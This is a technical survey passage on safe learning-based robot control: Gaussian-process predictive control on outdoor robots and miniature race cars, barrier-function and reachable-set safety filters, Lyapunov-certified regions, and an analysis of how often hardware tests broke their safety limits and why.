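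The controller also tightens the limits for only the first 20 of the 30 planned steps, to make the driving less conservative. For the last ten, only the predicted average position has to stay on the track. As the car moves, these steps become part of the first 20, and the controller has to apply the margin to them. By then there may be no plan that satisfies the tighter limits.

Soft constraints deal with this situation by allowing the plan to cross a limit, with a penalty that grows with the size of the crossing. If the penalty is steep enough, the controller chooses the same plan as with a hard limit whenever some plan satisfies that limit. When no plan does, the hard version returns no plan, while the soft version returns one with a small violation. The guarantee has already failed at that point, so soft constraints don't cause the failure, but they make it harder to notice.

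Each plan also starts with zero uncertainty, which assumes that the present state is known exactly. On the real miniature cars, sideways speed was so difficult to estimate that Hewing and colleagues left out the GP's correction for it, having seen no improvement from including it.

Some choices are conservative. The margin uses the direction of greatest uncertainty, even if it runs along the track rather than across it. The race car's plan also leaves out the steering corrections the controller will make later, which usually makes the predicted uncertainty grow faster than the real one. These choices may compensate for the others in practice, but nobody has proved that they do.

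Even without any approximations, the probability would apply to each step separately. A 9.6-second lap at 50 steps a second has 480 steps, so a 1 percent chance of leaving the track at each step would allow an average of almost five crossings per lap. SafeOpt's theorem is much stronger in this respect because its failure probability covers an entire tuning campaign.

### Outdoor robots that repeat a taught route

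In *Learning-based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control to Improve Vision-based Mobile Robot Path Tracking* (2015), Ostafew, Schoellig and colleagues used a GP to correct the plans of three outdoor robots weighing 50 to 600 kilograms. A person first drives the robot along a route while its cameras record a map of visual landmarks. The robot then repeats the route without GPS by comparing its camera images with the map. If it strays too far, it may hit something, and its view may change so much that it can no longer determine its position.

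All three robots used the same simple model, which assumed that a robot reaches the commanded speed immediately. This is wrong for a 600-kilogram vehicle. The GP learned the difference between the model's prediction and the robot's actual motion, including the effects of terrain and wheel slip. Its inputs included the previous speed and command so that it could represent a delayed response.

This version had no explicit limits on the tracking error and ignored the GP's standard deviation. On the first run, safety depended on driving slowly enough to keep errors tolerable and localization reliable. After that, a separate program adjusted the planned speed along the route based on the tracking errors and localization quality of earlier runs. The robots covered more than 3 kilometres at 0.35 to 1.2 metres per second. Ostafew and colleagues write that they did not explicitly consider the controller's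 robustness.

#### Adding limits and a margin

The Toronto group's next controller limited the robot's distance from the route and its deviation from the planned heading, and tightened both limits by three standard deviations. To estimate the uncertainty of future states, it passed a few well-chosen sample states through the model and computed the spread of the results. This handles nonlinear functions better than linearization does, but it is still an approximation.

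The researchers compared three controllers with the same GP and tuning: one without limits, one with limits but no margin, and one with limits and the margin.

| Test | No limits | Limits, no margin | Limits with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg robot on a concrete floor, 3 runs | Crossed the sideways limit at three turns in the first run | Crossed it at the same turns | No crossings |
| 900 kg robot on loose ground, 10 runs | Largest errors | Crossed the limit repeatedly | No crossings |
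| 900 kg robot on a 900-metre outdoor route, 5 runs | Not tested | Not tested | No crossings |

(For the first controller, "crossed" means that its error exceeded the limit that applied to the other two.)

This is unusually good evidence that the uncertainty estimate prevents violations, because the second and third controllers differ only in whether they use it. The controller without a margin slowed down for its limits but relied too heavily on the GP's average prediction. On loose ground, the heavy robot dug ruts that changed from run to run, and at one turn the ruts made the wheels slip. Only the controller with the margin got through that turn every time without crossing a limit.

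The controller's caution slowed the robot at first. On its first indoor run, it drove at about 0.5 metres per second, roughly half of what the robot could do, and it sped up as the GP collected data. On the outdoor route, the travel time fell by almost half over the five runs. By the fifth run, the program had stored more than 25,000 readings, but it used at most 180 at a time so that it could update the commands ten times a second. Berkenkamp and colleagues present the same robot as an example of slowing down for safety and driving faster after learning.

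The robot's top speed is 2 metres per second, so the 900-metre route takes at least 450 seconds, or 4,500 control steps. If the model were exactly right and the robot always drove at the edge of its tightened limits, about six of these steps would end beyond the real limit. None did, and the measured errors stayed well inside the limits. The researchers take this as a sign that the controller is still too conservative. The excess margin may also have hidden flaws in the uncertainty estimate, since it can absorb an error in σ.

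Much of the safety also came from the person who taught the route, because the robots had no obstacle detection. Someone had to choose a path with enough clearance and set the error limits before the experiment. The cameras measured the tracking errors, so a localization error would also have affected the record of violations.

The researchers warn that if the controller had learned the route in summer, it would probably be overconfident on its first drive through snow. The GP's standard deviation would be small because it had many readings from the same place at similar speeds, but none of those readings would apply to snow. The rotary drive had the same problem when its inertia changed and there was no task parameter to represent the change.

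### Miniature race cars

#### Two hundred simulated laps

The Zurich group first tested its controller in simulation. In *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars*, Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger (2017) randomly changed every parameter of the car model by up to 15 percent to create the "real" car, while the controller kept the original values. One lap with this uncorrected controller supplied 350 readings for the GP.

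They then simulated 200 laps with random disturbances for each controller. The crossing score in the table is the average squared distance by which the car exceeded the limit, multiplied by 1,000.

| Controller | Average lap time | Crossing score | Laps on which the car lost the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model only | 9.55 s | 65.1 | 8 |
| With a GP, ten representative points | 8.90 s | 1.2 | None |
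| With a GP, all 350 readings | 8.80 s | 0.7 | None |
| With the true model | 8.76 s | 2.9 | None |

The averages for the simple model exclude the eight laps on which the car lost the track, so they overstate this controller's performance. Zero failures in 200 laps are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.8 percent per lap.

The GP controllers were nearly as fast as the controller that used the true model, and they crossed the limits less. All the controllers predict the car's motion in steps of 30 milliseconds and assume that its speeds stay constant within each step, which makes even the true model's predictions slightly wrong. This error made the controller with the true model cut the track's corners, while the GP learned part of the error from measurements.

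The margin reduced violations but did not eliminate them, since the crossing scores are not zero, which is consistent with a multiplier of 1 and soft limits. The full GP was too slow for a real car because it took about 102 milliseconds to compute each plan, and only 30 were available. With ten representative points, planning took 12 milliseconds, plus 2.5 to choose the points.

#### Forty laps on the real track

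For the hardware test, Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger drove 20 laps with the simple model and trained the GP on 325 readings from these laps, choosing the kernel parameters that made the readings most probable. They then drove another 20 laps with the corrected controller.

| | Simple model | With the GP |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap time | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Fastest lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average prediction error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
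| Plans ready within 20 milliseconds | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The average lap became almost 7 percent faster, while the fastest lap improved by only 4 percent. Much of the gain therefore came from avoiding bad laps. The car with the simple model often reached higher top speeds but then had trouble braking for the next slow corner. The corrected controller drove more consistently and collided less with the track boundaries. Hewing and colleagues do not report collision counts, so the improvement in safety is visible only in the plotted paths.

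The margin's contribution is also unclear, because the second controller had both a better model and tightened limits, and Hewing and colleagues, unlike the Toronto researchers, did not test one without the other. The simple controller also produced almost a quarter of its plans late, mainly because it often had to change its plan drastically, and the delays presumably made its driving worse.

During the first 20 laps, the simple model was badly tuned, the driving was erratic, and the car hit the boundaries several times. All the data used by the safer controller came from these laps. The experiment shows that a GP can make a predictive controller faster and safer after a period of unsafe driving, which is easier than exploring safely from the start. This was a sensible way to save effort because the cars were toy-sized and the collisions were light.

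### Moving to full-size cars

The Zurich researchers later put a similar controller on a full-size electric driverless race car built by students, for which twenty laps with collisions would be unacceptable. The controller kept 300 readings, replaced less informative ones as the car drove, and reduced lap times by about 10 percent.

On such a car, the first data have to come from slow driving, which provides little information about fast driving. The sideways force in a corner grows with the square of the speed, so a car at 80 percent of its top cornering speed needs only 64 percent of the maximum sideways force. Tyres respond almost proportionally to steering at moderate forces, then lose grip within a narrow range. A GP trained on data from moderate forces with a long lengthscale could extend this trend, with little predicted uncertainty, into the range where the car slides. The quadrotor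 crashed for a similar reason, suddenly losing control after a series of improving results.

The controller can reduce this risk by raising the speed gradually, so that each lap adds readings just beyond the previous ones. The margin helps keep the increases gradual only if the kernel's lengthscale is short enough, and fitting the kernel to slow laps may well make the lengthscale too long.

*Learning-based model predictive control with moving horizon state estimation for autonomous racing* (2025) still uses the same basic method. It trains a GP for each state on laps driven by the ordinary predictive controller, and the corrected model then lets the car drive more aggressively. The training errors are differences between the controller's simple model and a much more detailed vehicle model, so they leave out anything the detailed model also gets wrong, such as the effect of an unexpected patch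 of dust on a real track.

### Tuning a race car without a motion model

Safe tuning on the same kind of vehicle changes a few of the controller's settings instead of its model.

Researchers in Munich used this idea to bring a full-size race car closer to its handling limit. Their method adjusts a scale factor for the largest accelerations that the trajectory planner may request, both along and across the direction of travel, whereas many methods for computing a racing line assume that the friction between tyre and road is known. Cornering speed rises with the square root of the sideways acceleration, so raising the factor from 0.8 to 0.9 lets the car take a given corner about 6 percent faster.

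The result covers the planner, the controller and the car together, including unmodelled errors. This matters because the usable limit depends on the controller as well as the tyres. Each correction uses some of the available grip, so a controller that needs fewer corrections can drive closer to the physical limit. The method can also be added to existing software. The researchers tested it in simulation with different vehicle set-ups before running it on the real car.

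A single factor is less flexible than a learned motion model. If one corner is slippery, the factor has to fall for the whole lap, whereas a GP that detects the condition can slow the car only in that corner. Learning one fixed task lap by lap is similarly inflexible because it does not prepare a car for overtaking or for an obstacle on the track, which Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger give as a reason to learn the motion instead. But tuning a single number takes little data, and each result shows directly whether the real car stayed within its limits.

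The two approaches can also be combined, because a predictive controller has settings to tune. On miniature race cars in Zurich, a goal-directed search similar to GoOSE tuned the controller's weights on progress and accuracy, subject to a minimum level of performance.

### Stronger guarantees for predictive control

A plan can satisfy every limit and still lead into danger just after it ends. A full-size car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 12 metres in the 0.6 seconds that the miniature cars planned ahead, but it would need 20 metres to stop at a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared.

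The slides by Berkenkamp and colleagues describe a method that closes this gap. At every step, the controller computes two plans that begin with the same command. One explores, and the other leads back to a set of states from which a known controller keeps the vehicle safe. If the controller cannot find a new pair of plans, it continues with the previous return plan. A predictive safety filter applies a similar check to commands from another controller.

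The method also replaces the Gaussian approximation with a region that contains the vehicle's true state at all planned steps with a chosen probability. Under suitable conditions, a theorem then guarantees that the vehicle can always return to the safe set. This is a much stronger claim than the one behind the race car's margin, but it depends on a correct kernel and a valid confidence multiplier.

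The guarantee requires caution and computing time. The robot can explore only as far as the safe set allows, because it must always be able to return. Hewing and colleagues considered strict regions of this kind for their cars but rejected them as typically very conservative and demanding to compute. The slides show the Toronto robot, whose controller predates the theorem and uses the approximate margin. The guarantee therefore applies to a different algorithm from the one used in the successful drives.

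Robust predictive control is another way to get a strict guarantee. It assumes a fixed bound on the model's errors and plans for the worst case within it, so there is no distribution to approximate. *From Data to Safe Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) argues that the theory is strong, but that applications typically rely on simplified assumptions about the errors that do not match experiments. The paper instead determines the bounds from data with an iterative procedure, and plans for errors in the estimated state as well as in the model. The controller therefore does not need to know the vehicle's exact position and speed. The guarantee no longer holds if the robot encounters an error larger than the bounds derived from past data.

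## Overriding a learning controller with reachable sets and barrier functions

On the race cars, one program chose every command, so its designers had to combine the racing task, the learned model and the safety limits in a single optimization. A safety filter handles safety separately. A learner, or a person with a joystick, proposes a command, and the filter replaces it only if it would bring the machine too close to a state from which a violation is unavoidable. GoSafe's backup switch is similar but relies on earlier safe trials, whereas most safety filters use a model of how the machine moves.

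### Reachable sets and barrier functions

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 12 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 6 to 10 metres per second squared, depending on the grip. In the worst case it needs 12 metres to stop (v²/2a = 144/12). The learner can still choose its own commands when the car is farther away than that, but at 12 metres the filter has to brake as hard as possible.

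A reachable-set certificate covers every state of a machine in this way. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, define a safety function that amounts to

V(x) = max over commands, min over disturbances, of the smallest future margin l(x(t)),

where l is the distance to the nearest limit and x(t) is the path that starts in state x. The disturbance stands for everything that the motion model leaves out. V is therefore the smallest margin the machine will ever have if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. For the car at 12 metres per second, V is the distance to the wall minus 12 metres. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set. The filter applies the learner's command while V(x) > 0 and the safest available command otherwise.

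The certificate depends on the assumed range of disturbances. If the filter assumes that the brakes always achieve at least 8 metres per second squared, it starts braking 9 metres from the wall, and a car that achieves only 6 hits the wall at 6 metres per second. A range that is too wide is safe but keeps the learner out of states it could use. A GP can narrow the range with data. If it shows that the brakes achieve at least 7.5 rather than 6, the filter can wait until 9.6 metres from the wall instead of 12.

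Computing V usually means solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a differential equation, on a grid of states, which is practical only for machines with few state variables.

Control barrier functions avoid this grid, provided that someone can find a suitable function h that is at least zero inside the safe set and negative outside it. A simple form of the condition on each command u is

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x),

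where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command and γ is a positive constant. The machine may approach the edge of the safe set, but ever more slowly as h gets smaller. Take a robot that follows speed commands almost instantly, with h as its distance to a wall and γ = 1 per second. Two metres from the wall it may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and half a metre away at up to 0.5. If the learner commands a higher speed, the filter chooses the closest command that satisfies the condition. The car needs a different h, one that includes its stopping distance, because it cannot lose speed instantly.

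A reachable-set filter of this kind passes the learner's commands through unchanged until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, then replaces them entirely. A barrier filter intervenes earlier but changes each command as little as possible.

### Quadrotor flights with an online check of the model

Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues presented an early combination of reachable sets and GPs in *Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes* (2014). The later paper, which became a journal article in 2019, extended the theory and added new flight experiments. Besides learning from data, the method checks during the flight whether the model behind the safe set still fits the measurements. It has four steps:

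1. **Measure the disturbance.** The program subtracts the acceleration that a simple model predicts from the measured acceleration.
2. **Bound it.** A GP turns these differences into an interval at every combination of height and vertical speed. Each interval contains the true disturbance with 95 percent probability if the GP is right.
3. **Compute the safe set.** The program solves the worst-case problem for these intervals and stores V and the safest commands in a table. This took about two seconds.
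4. **Check the intervals.** Until the next recomputation, the program uses new measurements to update the probability that the disturbance at the present state is still inside its interval. If this probability falls below a threshold, the filter takes over, even in the interior of the safe set.

For example, suppose the GP first predicts a disturbance of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared. The 95 percent interval is then about ±1. If new readings move the prediction to 0.8 and the standard deviation stays the same, the probability that the true disturbance is inside the old interval falls to 64 percent. With a threshold of 80 percent, the filter would intervene.

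Early intervention makes sense because the model doesn't have to be right everywhere. V is zero at the edge of the safe set, and states with equal V form contour lines, like points of equal height on a map. Fisac and colleagues prove that if the intervals are correct all along one contour line between the vehicle and the edge, the safest commands can stop the vehicle from crossing that line. A vehicle that turns back early has more contour lines between it and the edge, and the intervals need to be correct along only one of them.

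A full check would compute the probability that at least one whole contour line is valid. Existing numerical methods could do this efficiently for only about 25 points, too few to be of much use, so Fisac and colleagues checked only the current state. This local check, which they call a "useful heuristic effort", is fast but provides no guarantee for the rest of the flight.

#### What happened in the flights

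The researchers used two quadrotors, a Pelican and a lighter Hummingbird, and a motion-capture system. An onboard controller kept each vehicle stable sideways, so the learner and the filter only had to control vertical flight. The limits were the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. To calibrate the simple model, the researchers put each vehicle on a scale and measured how much different thrust commands reduced the reading.

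The learner was a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusted the feedback gains of the height controller. In the first test all the gains started at zero, so the Pelican fell when the learner first took control in mid-air. The filter commanded full thrust at the edge of the safe set and stopped the vehicle just above the floor. For a while the learner regained control only briefly, which slowed its progress because flying under the filter's commands taught it little about the effects of its own commands. After about 40 seconds the vehicle climbed towards its target height, and after 60 it roughly followed a path that alternated between 1.5 and 0.1 metres.

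| Test | Disturbance range (m/s²) | Online check | Overrides | Contact with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained learner, Pelican | Fixed at ±1.5 | Off | Continual at first, later only in fast descents | None |
| Recomputed safe set, Pelican | ±1.5, then from the GP | On | Several for low confidence after the first update, none after the second | None |
| Fan, Hummingbird | Fixed at ±2 | On | Near the floor, once the fan was running | None |
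| Fan, Hummingbird | Fixed at ±2 | Off | Only at the edge of the safe set | Repeated |

In the second test, the first GP update used only ten seconds of flight data and produced a safe set that was too large, so its certificate was false. Shortly afterwards, the measured disturbances repeatedly came close to the ends of their intervals. In response, the filter kept the quadrotor away from the floor, although the faulty safe set allowed it to descend. An update based on 20 seconds of data gave a safe set between the first two in size, and the learner could then follow its path again. The quadrotor eventually flew outside the conservative original safe set, but it stayed inside the final one throughout the test, including the time before the program had computed that set.

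The program refitted the kernel to each new batch of data, which Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid doing in safe tuning. The first batch seems to have made the bounds too narrow, but this quadrotor had a second safeguard that could act within the same flight.

In the fan test, the researchers introduced an unmodelled disturbance about 45 seconds into the flight by switching on a fan that stood on the floor and blew sideways and slightly upwards at the Hummingbird. The onboard controller had to work harder to hold the vehicle's position and attitude in the airflow, which disturbed its vertical motion, more strongly near the floor. Without the online check, the quadrotor hit the ground several times, even though the filter still switched to the safest commands at the edge of its safe set. With the check, it turned back before reaching the worst of the airflow, and did so again the next time the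 planned path led downwards.

This is strong evidence for the check, because both flights used the same fixed disturbance range. But the published comparison shows only one flight of each kind, and the set-up favoured the method. The airflow increased gradually, which gave the program time to detect it. The safest command near the floor was to climb, which also took the vehicle away from the fan. A sudden gust, or a disturbance that grew stronger with height, would be a harder test.

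The GP determined the safe set only in the second flight test. This was the only test of the complete method, and the problem had two state variables. In the first test, the filter relied entirely on a range that the researchers had chosen, and in the third, the GP monitored a range chosen this way.

### Barrier functions on mobile robots

The Robotarium in Atlanta is a laboratory whose small wheeled robots anyone can program over the internet. According to *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (2019), hundreds of people have run thousands of experiments there. Many of their programs contain no collision avoidance, so the laboratory passes every command through a barrier filter. Wheel slip and lost data packets can still cause collisions, because the ordinary filter assumes the robots move exactly as commanded.

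Emam, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation*, added a learned error range. For two robots with positions p₁ and p₂, the barrier function is

h = ‖p₁ − p₂‖² − δ²,

where δ is a robot's diameter, 12 centimetres. Their version of the condition has 700h³ on the right-hand side instead of γh, which hardly restricts distant robots but slows close ones sharply. Between a separation of 30 centimetres and one of 20, the permitted closing speed falls about 17-fold.

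Three Gaussian processes (GPs) estimate how the real forward motion and turning differ from the commands. The filter allows for errors of up to two standard deviations on either side of each prediction and requires the condition to hold for every combination of extremes, 16 for each pair of robots. Until a robot has collected 50 readings, the filter uses a wide preset range instead. The robots then drive to wherever the GPs are most uncertain, and the filter prevents collisions on the way.

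The arena is nearly uniform, so the researchers created a disturbance for the GPs to learn by reducing all commands by 20 percent in one quarter of the arena. They report that the robust filter lowered the number of constraint violations during autonomous operation. Wheeled robots are an easy case for such a filter because stopping satisfies the condition in their motion model, so an acceptable command is always available.

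*Gaussian Control Barrier Functions* (2022) uses a GP to represent the barrier function itself instead of the errors in the motion model. The safe region can then have almost any shape, and a robot can build it up from its own readings. Three tests used a Crazyflie 2.1 quadrotor. In the first, the vehicle had to stay inside an arbitrarily shaped region. In the second, it built its safe region as it explored, while avoiding fixed obstacles. The third repeated the first with noisy position readings and compared the result with an ordinary barrier function. A computer on the ground stored up to 300 readings and corrected a command in less than 5 milliseconds.

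Neural networks can also learn barrier functions, although without a GP's error bars. In *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024), a robot received a constant command to accelerate forwards along a hallway full of obstacles. The filter steered it around them and stopped it in front of the last one. In a forest, a person tried to drive the robot into trees and foliage, and the filter again prevented a collision. These are only two demonstrations, but they tested the filter on commands about as bad as an untrained learner's would be.

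#### When no command satisfies the condition

A robot arm with springs in its joints is a harder case than a wheeled robot. The springs make contact with people gentler, but each motor moves its joint only indirectly, so a torque command acts on the fourth derivative of the joint's angle. In *Safe Learning-Based Control of Elastic Joint Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2022) used a GP to learn these dynamics, but tested the method only in simulation, on an arm with two joints.

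Their study shows how a GP-based barrier filter can fail even when its error bounds are correct. Suppose the GP predicts that one unit of command will change the motion by 10 units, give or take 12. The command might then push the joint the wrong way, and a larger command would only increase the possible error. Near the limit, the filter may find no command that satisfies the barrier condition for every possible error.

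Lederer and colleagues therefore switch to a cruder model when the GP is too uncertain. This backup uses only known upper and lower bounds on the arm's inertia and stiffness, which are enough to predict at least the direction in which a command will push the arm. They simulated 100 random movements that would have taken one joint past its limit.

| Controller | Cases without an acceptable command | Mean squared tracking error |
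|---|---|---|
| GP only | 77 | Not available because of the failures |
| Crude model only | 0 | 0.0754 |
| Switching between the two | 0 | 0.0370 |

The Gaussian process (GP) halved the tracking error, and the prior bounds ensured that an acceptable command always existed. Learning would be harder on a real arm because the method assumes noise-free measurements of each joint's angle and its first three derivatives. Sensors rarely measure those derivatives directly, and estimating them from measured angles amplifies noise.

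### Predictive safety filters on miniature race cars

A predictive safety filter doesn't compute the full safe set in advance. At every step it looks for one backup trajectory that starts as closely as possible to the proposed command, stays within the limits and ends in a small set of states that are known to be safe. In its basic form, it solves

minimize ‖u₀ − u_d‖²,

where u_d is the proposed command and u₀ is the first command of the backup trajectory. If the proposed command can begin such a trajectory, the two are equal and the filter changes nothing. Otherwise, the machine receives the nearest command that can.

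*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) tested this filter on a 1:28 scale remote-controlled car on a track 80 centimetres wide. The filter planned 60 steps ahead and corrected the steering and motor commands 80 times a second. Each backup trajectory had to end with the car close to the centre line, moving steadily in the right direction, so that a simple controller could keep it on the track from there.

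In the first experiment, a person drove the car with a joystick. While the driver steered normally, the filter passed the commands on almost unchanged. The driver then deliberately failed to turn at corners and swerved towards the wall. The filter corrected both the steering and the throttle, and the car stayed on the track.

In the second experiment, a neural network learned to imitate a predictive racing controller. The network drove the real car for several laps, the controller computed what it would have done in each state the car had visited, and the network trained on these answers before driving again. During the first round, the network tried to cut corners and the filter had to intervene many times. By about the fifth round, the filter made almost no major interventions.

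Tearle and colleagues report that the car never left the track in either experiment. They show the filter's interventions as colours along the car's path but do not count them, and they did no unfiltered run for comparison, so it isn't possible to calculate how often the car would have left the track without the filter. The deliberate swerves and the network's early mistakes did put the car at risk, which makes this a more demanding test than one in which the learner already drives well. Hewing and colleagues collected their training data on the earlier miniature cars during 20 laps that included several collisions. A filter could have prevented many of these, but only if it had an accurate model of the car from the start.

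The filter had no GP and no margin for errors in its model of the car and tyres. Its theory also does not fully cover a real track, because the final safe set is valid for bends of constant curvature and the car also had to pass from one bend to the next. The researchers ran 1,000 computer searches for a state from which the car would leave the set and found none, although such searches can miss one. The constraints for the track edges and the final set were also soft.

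*Chronos and CRS* (2022) includes the same type of filter in a software package for a miniature car and shows paths driven in simulation and on hardware. To reduce computing time, *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) replaces the repeated trajectory search with a learned approximation. So far, this approximation has kept a miniature car away from obstacles only in simulation.

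A safe filter can also interfere with the task. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compares three learned filters in 1,000 simulated races each. One that accounted for only collisions and track limits was safe in 98.2 percent of races, but it often left the car stuck behind a slower opponent and averaged one overtaking manoeuvre per race. A filter that also required the car to reach and keep the lead was safe in 98.0 percent of races and averaged 9.6 manoeuvres. The paper also tests the second approach on a real four-legged robot that jumps across gaps.

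### Growing a Lyapunov-certified region

A Lyapunov function v(x) works like a measure of energy: it is zero at a resting point, such as a pendulum balanced upright, and positive everywhere else. If a controller lowers v at every step from all states with v(x) ≤ c, the machine cannot leave this region and eventually settles. With a GP model of the motion, the condition becomes

upper bound on v(x_next) < v(x) for all x ≠ 0 with v(x) ≤ c.

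Suppose v is 10 now and the GP predicts 8 after the next step. With β = 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the upper bound is 9, so the state passes. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the bound is 11, so the state fails. Experiments inside the certified region reduce the uncertainty near its edge, so c can increase and the region grows.

Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues introduced this method in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) and tested it in simulation. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) added a way to improve the controller while the region grows. It proves that, given a bound on the RKHS norm of the model error, the experiments have a high probability of never taking the system out of the region from which it can recover. In the paper's demonstration, a neural network learned to balance a simulated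 pendulum without letting it fall.

No learner seems to have used a GP to expand a Lyapunov-certified region in a published hardware test. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) says such methods are difficult to deploy because they need a safe controller or safe region to begin with, their error bounds tend to be very cautious, and GPs are hard to tune and scale when a robot has many state variables. The program also has to check the Lyapunov condition across a fine grid of states, as in reachability analysis.

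The Lyapunov condition is also stricter than safety requires, because the Lyapunov function v has to fall throughout the region. A barrier function can rise and fall as long as the machine stays inside the safe set. *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (2017) uses barrier functions to give the learner this extra freedom.

The closest physical result is the second flight test by Fisac and colleagues, in which the quadrotor's certified set of states grew during learning. The certificate came from reachability analysis and covered collisions with the floor and ceiling, but not the stability of the learned controller, which a Lyapunov certificate would have to establish.

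## How often limits were broken, and why

Most hardware tests of certified methods ended without a violation, and most violations did no lasting damage. The table lists the tests from the earlier sections with reported outcomes. The certificate covered single commands in the last four rows and whole trials in all the others.

| System | Trials | Violations | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, limit on a combined cost | 30 flights in 1 run | None | |
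| Quadrotor, limit on tracking error alone | 1 run, flights not reported | 1 | Serious crash, experiment stopped |
| Quadrotor, added limit on angular velocity | 2 runs, flights not reported | None | |
| Small quadrotor, SafeOpt learning throughout, conditions changed during the run | 10 runs of up to 20 flights | 2 | Crashes |
| Small quadrotor, SafeOpt with a fixed learning budget, same change | 10 runs of up to 20 flights | 2 | Crashes |
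| Small quadrotor, restarting method, same change | 10 runs of up to 20 flights | None | |
| Free-electron laser, minimum pulse energy | Not reported | None | |
| Proton accelerator, low intensity | 3 runs, trials not reported | No interlock | |
| Proton accelerator, full intensity | 3 runs, one of them stopped after 110 trials | 1 | Interlock stopped the beam |
| Rotary drive, with a task parameter | 2 runs, the longer with 250 trials | None | |
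| Rotary drive, without a task parameter | 1 run | Several | No damage reported |
| Linear axis | 200 settings in 2 runs | None | |
| Engine fuel system | 50 measurements in 2 runs | 1 | Pressure slightly over the limit |
| Car steering controller | 28 laps in 2 runs | None | |
| Car heat pump | 22 trials in 3 runs | None | |
| Diode sensor, fixed limit | 100 trials in 1 run | 1 | None, probably a faulty measurement |
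| Furuta pendulum, GoSafe | Several runs of more than 120 trials | None | |
| Robot arm, GoSafeOpt and SafeOpt | 300 trials in 6 runs | None | |
| Four-legged robot, GoSafeOpt | About 300 trials in 3 runs | None | |
| Outdoor robots, predictive control with a margin | 18 drives | None | |
| Miniature race car, predictive control with a GP | 20 laps | Not counted | Light collisions |
| Quadrotor, reachable-set filter | 4 flights | Repeated in 1 flight | Contact with the floor |
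| Miniature race car, predictive safety filter | Laps not reported | None | |

SafeOpt's theorem limits the share of tuning runs that contain any violation, so I count runs rather than trials. The tuning rows contain 31 runs with a known number of violations, excluding those in which conditions changed and the algorithm had no measurement of the change. Four of the 31 had a violation, one each on the quadrotor, the accelerator, the fuel system and the diode. That is about one run in eight, whereas a failure probability of δ = 0.05 would allow one in twenty.

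The difference could easily be chance, because a 95 percent confidence interval for four in 31 extends from about 4 to 30 percent. The comparison also doesn't test the theorem fairly, because almost all these runs used a smaller confidence multiplier than the theorem requires. The true rate may be higher than the published one, because researchers are probably less likely to publish a tuning run that broke the machine.

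### How much a clean run can show

Suppose every trial has the same chance p of a violation and all the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with n clean trials at 95 percent confidence,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. For the first quadrotor's 30 flights, this upper limit is 9.5 percent. (The two-sided intervals in earlier sections are a little wider, and the corresponding one here would end at 11.6 percent.) Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 clean trials, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995. Only a few tests in the table come near 300 clean trials, and the robot arm's total combines two algorithms.

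The same formula applies to whole runs. A team would need 59 clean runs to show that fewer than one run in twenty contains a violation. The largest hardware comparison in the table has ten runs per method.

These calculations are too favourable, because trials in the same run are not independent. The algorithm chooses each trial based on the results of earlier ones. Its first trials stay close to the seed, and once it has converged, it may keep repeating a known safe setting, as on the rotary drive. Such repeats provide almost no evidence about the risk of trying a new setting.

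All the trials in a run also share one model. Suppose the lengthscale is too long for one machine in ten, and every run on such a machine ends in a violation while runs on the others never do. A test of 30 trials on a single machine would then have a nine in ten chance of finishing without a violation. Another 300 clean trials on the same machine would add no information, and only tests on other machines would reveal the problem.

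### Four causes of violations

Researchers most often cite wrong kernel parameters as the cause. Stenger and colleagues attribute the violations in the Munich race-car work to them, without giving a number. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* also attributes violations in two other studies, including the rotary-drive study, to refitting the kernel during the search. However, the violations that König and colleagues describe in the rotary-drive study came from leaving out the task parameter, and it is unclear whether the paper's comment refers to hardware.

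Many teams therefore fix the kernel parameters before the first trial. Stenger and colleagues list eight studies that report doing so, including the race-car study, but fixed parameters can still be wrong from the start.

Noise causes violations when the true value is close to its limit. This is one of two possible explanations for the interlock at the proton accelerator, and it may also explain the single small crossing in the fuel system. For machines on which a false alarm is expensive, Fiedler and colleagues suggest that if the noise can never exceed E, the true value should be kept at least E inside the limit, so that the noisy reading also stays inside it. The safety margin in the low-intensity accelerator runs had the same purpose.

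A certificate based on correct data can be false if conditions change. The small quadrotors of Holzapfel and colleagues crashed after such a change, and the rotary drive without a task parameter broke its limits for the same reason. The quadrotor that hit the floor near a fan is a similar case, but for single commands.

The remaining cause is a constraint that does not measure the danger. The first quadrotor to crash had a limit only on its tracking error, which kept falling until the vehicle lost control. Berkenkamp and colleagues write that their kernel parameters for this task were conservative for the real system. Shorter lengthscales would have made the steps smaller but probably only delayed the crash, because the algorithm would have kept certifying more aggressive gains as long as tracking was good.

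The diode's violation fits none of these causes, because the researchers concluded that the measurement itself was faulty.

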